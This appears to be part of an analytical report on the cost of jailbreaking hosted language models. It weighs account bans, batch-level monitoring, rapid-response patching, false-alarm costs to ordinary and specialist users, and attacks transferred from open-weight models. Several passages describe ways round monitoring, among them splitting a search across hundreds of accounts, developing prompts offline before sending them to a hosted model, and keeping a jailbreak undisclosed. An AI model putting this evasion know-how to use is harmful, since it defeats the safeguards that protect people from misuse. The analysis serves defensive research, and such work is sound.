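The exemption greatly lowers the price. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in the full paper, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, that the search sets off many flags, which would lead to bans on a range of systems under realistic conditions. If the monitor flagged one query in ten and each flag got a $10 account banned, 660,000 queries would use up 66,000 accounts, at a cost of $660,000. The actual share of flagged queries may be quite different, but an ordinary attacker would clearly pay more than $330. That figure also leaves out months of research and development.

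Davies and colleagues conclude that defences which judge one interaction at a time are unlikely to stop such attacks on their own, even if the classifiers improve. They recommend adding batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many queries. Bans after repeated flags are a simple version of this. A rate limit is a weak substitute because an attacker can split the search across accounts. At 1,000 queries a day, the search against Anthropic's classifier would take 660 days on one account but one day on 660 accounts. Hundreds of thousands of queries from one search should be much easier to spot by comparing accounts than the handful of tasks in Brown's campaigns, but this is a guess. The re-tests of image defences are a good reason to test such monitoring against adapted attacks before relying on it.

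### Patching after a few observed attacks

Once a universal jailbreak exists, the provider's best option is to make it stop working. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) measured how well a provider can do this after seeing very few examples. They used six kinds of attack, including PAIR and many-shot jailbreaking. For each kind, they had a language model make 1,000 attempts to write jailbreaks similar to an observed one for other harmful requests. They then trained a safeguard classifier on the results and on harmless queries.

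After one example of each kind of attack, the best method had cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on new attacks of the same kind and more than 15-fold on variants that were new to the classifier. The average success rate over both groups was about 1.3% with the generated examples and 12% without them. The target models, such as GPT-4o, date from 2024 or earlier, so the remaining rates are weak evidence about current systems.

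In the ban model, the difference between a 240-fold and a 15-fold cut in the success rate greatly changes how many accounts an attacker needs. Suppose a jailbreak works 60% of the time before the patch, and d is 0.1 afterwards. A 240-fold cut leaves p at 0.25%, and the attacker needs about 41 accounts per success. A 15-fold cut leaves p at 4%, and the attacker needs only three or four. A patch of this quality therefore does little to stop an attacker who can produce a good variant. Peng's variants were chosen in advance, so they don't show what happens when somebody adapts an attack to the patched classifier.

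The retrained classifier refused only slightly more harmless queries than before. But the harmless training examples came from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations as the test queries, so the classifier may do worse on other traffic.

Patching also depends on the provider noticing the jailbreak. The benchmark assumes that somebody can recognise a harmful reply after the model has sent it. An attacker who tells nobody about a jailbreak and triggers no alarms may keep using it for a long time. Clymer's hypothetical developer therefore pays for reported jailbreaks, buys them on black markets when the price is low enough, and updates its models every 24 hours.

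Patching a jailbreak quickly helps most when the attacker needs many answers. If a jailbreak that cost $10,000 to find works on 50 requests instead of 500 before it is patched, each answer costs $200 instead of $20. If a single answer is enough to do serious harm, the attacker will already have it by the time the jailbreak is patched.

### What tight limits cost other users

If a provider banned users after one flag, many innocent people would lose their accounts. Anthropic's final classifier system flagged 0.05% of queries. If all those flags were false alarms and fell on users at random, someone who sent 1,000 queries would have a 39% chance of at least one flag.

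Allowing more flags protects these users but makes attacks cheaper. The table keeps p = 0.0001 and d = 0.1 for the attacker. It also includes a specialist, perhaps a virologist, whose legitimate questions trigger a false alarm 1% of the time:

| Flags before a ban | Attacker's accounts per success | Cost at $10 each | Ordinary user banned within 1,000 queries | Specialist banned within 1,000 queries |
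| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,001 | $10,010 | 39% | Nearly 100% |
| 3 | 334 | $3,340 | 1.4% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 100 | $1,000 | Practically 0% | 54% |

Banning an account at the third flag instead of the first prevents most wrongful bans of ordinary users, but it lets an attacker make three times as many flagged attempts per account. It does almost nothing for specialists whose work resembles an attack. No number of flags separates them well from attackers, so a provider would have to check who they are and apply different rules to them. Many people will not want to identify themselves to use a chatbot, and some can't.

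Monitoring across accounts has a similar problem, because security staff at a hundred companies who ask about the same newly published software flaw will look like a group of related accounts. A refused query harms them less than a ban, which is a good reason to let automatic monitors refuse queries and leave bans to a slower review.

### Open weights and transferred attacks

None of these limits restricts an attacker who has the model's weights. Someone running a downloaded model needs no account, so no provider can count their queries, flag them or compare them with other people's. The attacker can use prompts as long as the model and hardware can handle, and can leave out the safeguard classifier. The developer can publish a safer version, but the old copies keep working. The same applies to a hosted model if its weights leak.

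Hosted models are also vulnerable to attacks developed on other models. An attacker can make hundreds of thousands of attempts on an open-weight model and send only the finished prompt to the hosted one, so the provider's records contain one query instead of a search. Chen and colleagues said that their stateful defence cannot detect this.

They separately tested training the image classifier on attacks made against other models. Without this training, the classifier's error rate was 59% to 74% on transferred attacks that counted any wrong label as a success. With it, the rate fell to 14% to 16%, about the same as on unaltered images. But the training also nearly doubled the error rate ordinary users would see on unaltered images, from 7.8% to 14.6%.

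Transfer between language models is often unreliable, as the 15% plateau in Ehghaghi and colleagues' experiment showed. This gives the hosted provider some protection, but bans add little to it. If each transferred prompt had a 15% chance of working and a 10% chance of being flagged, the attacker would succeed on 60% of accounts. Each success would therefore take fewer than two accounts on average and cost about $17.
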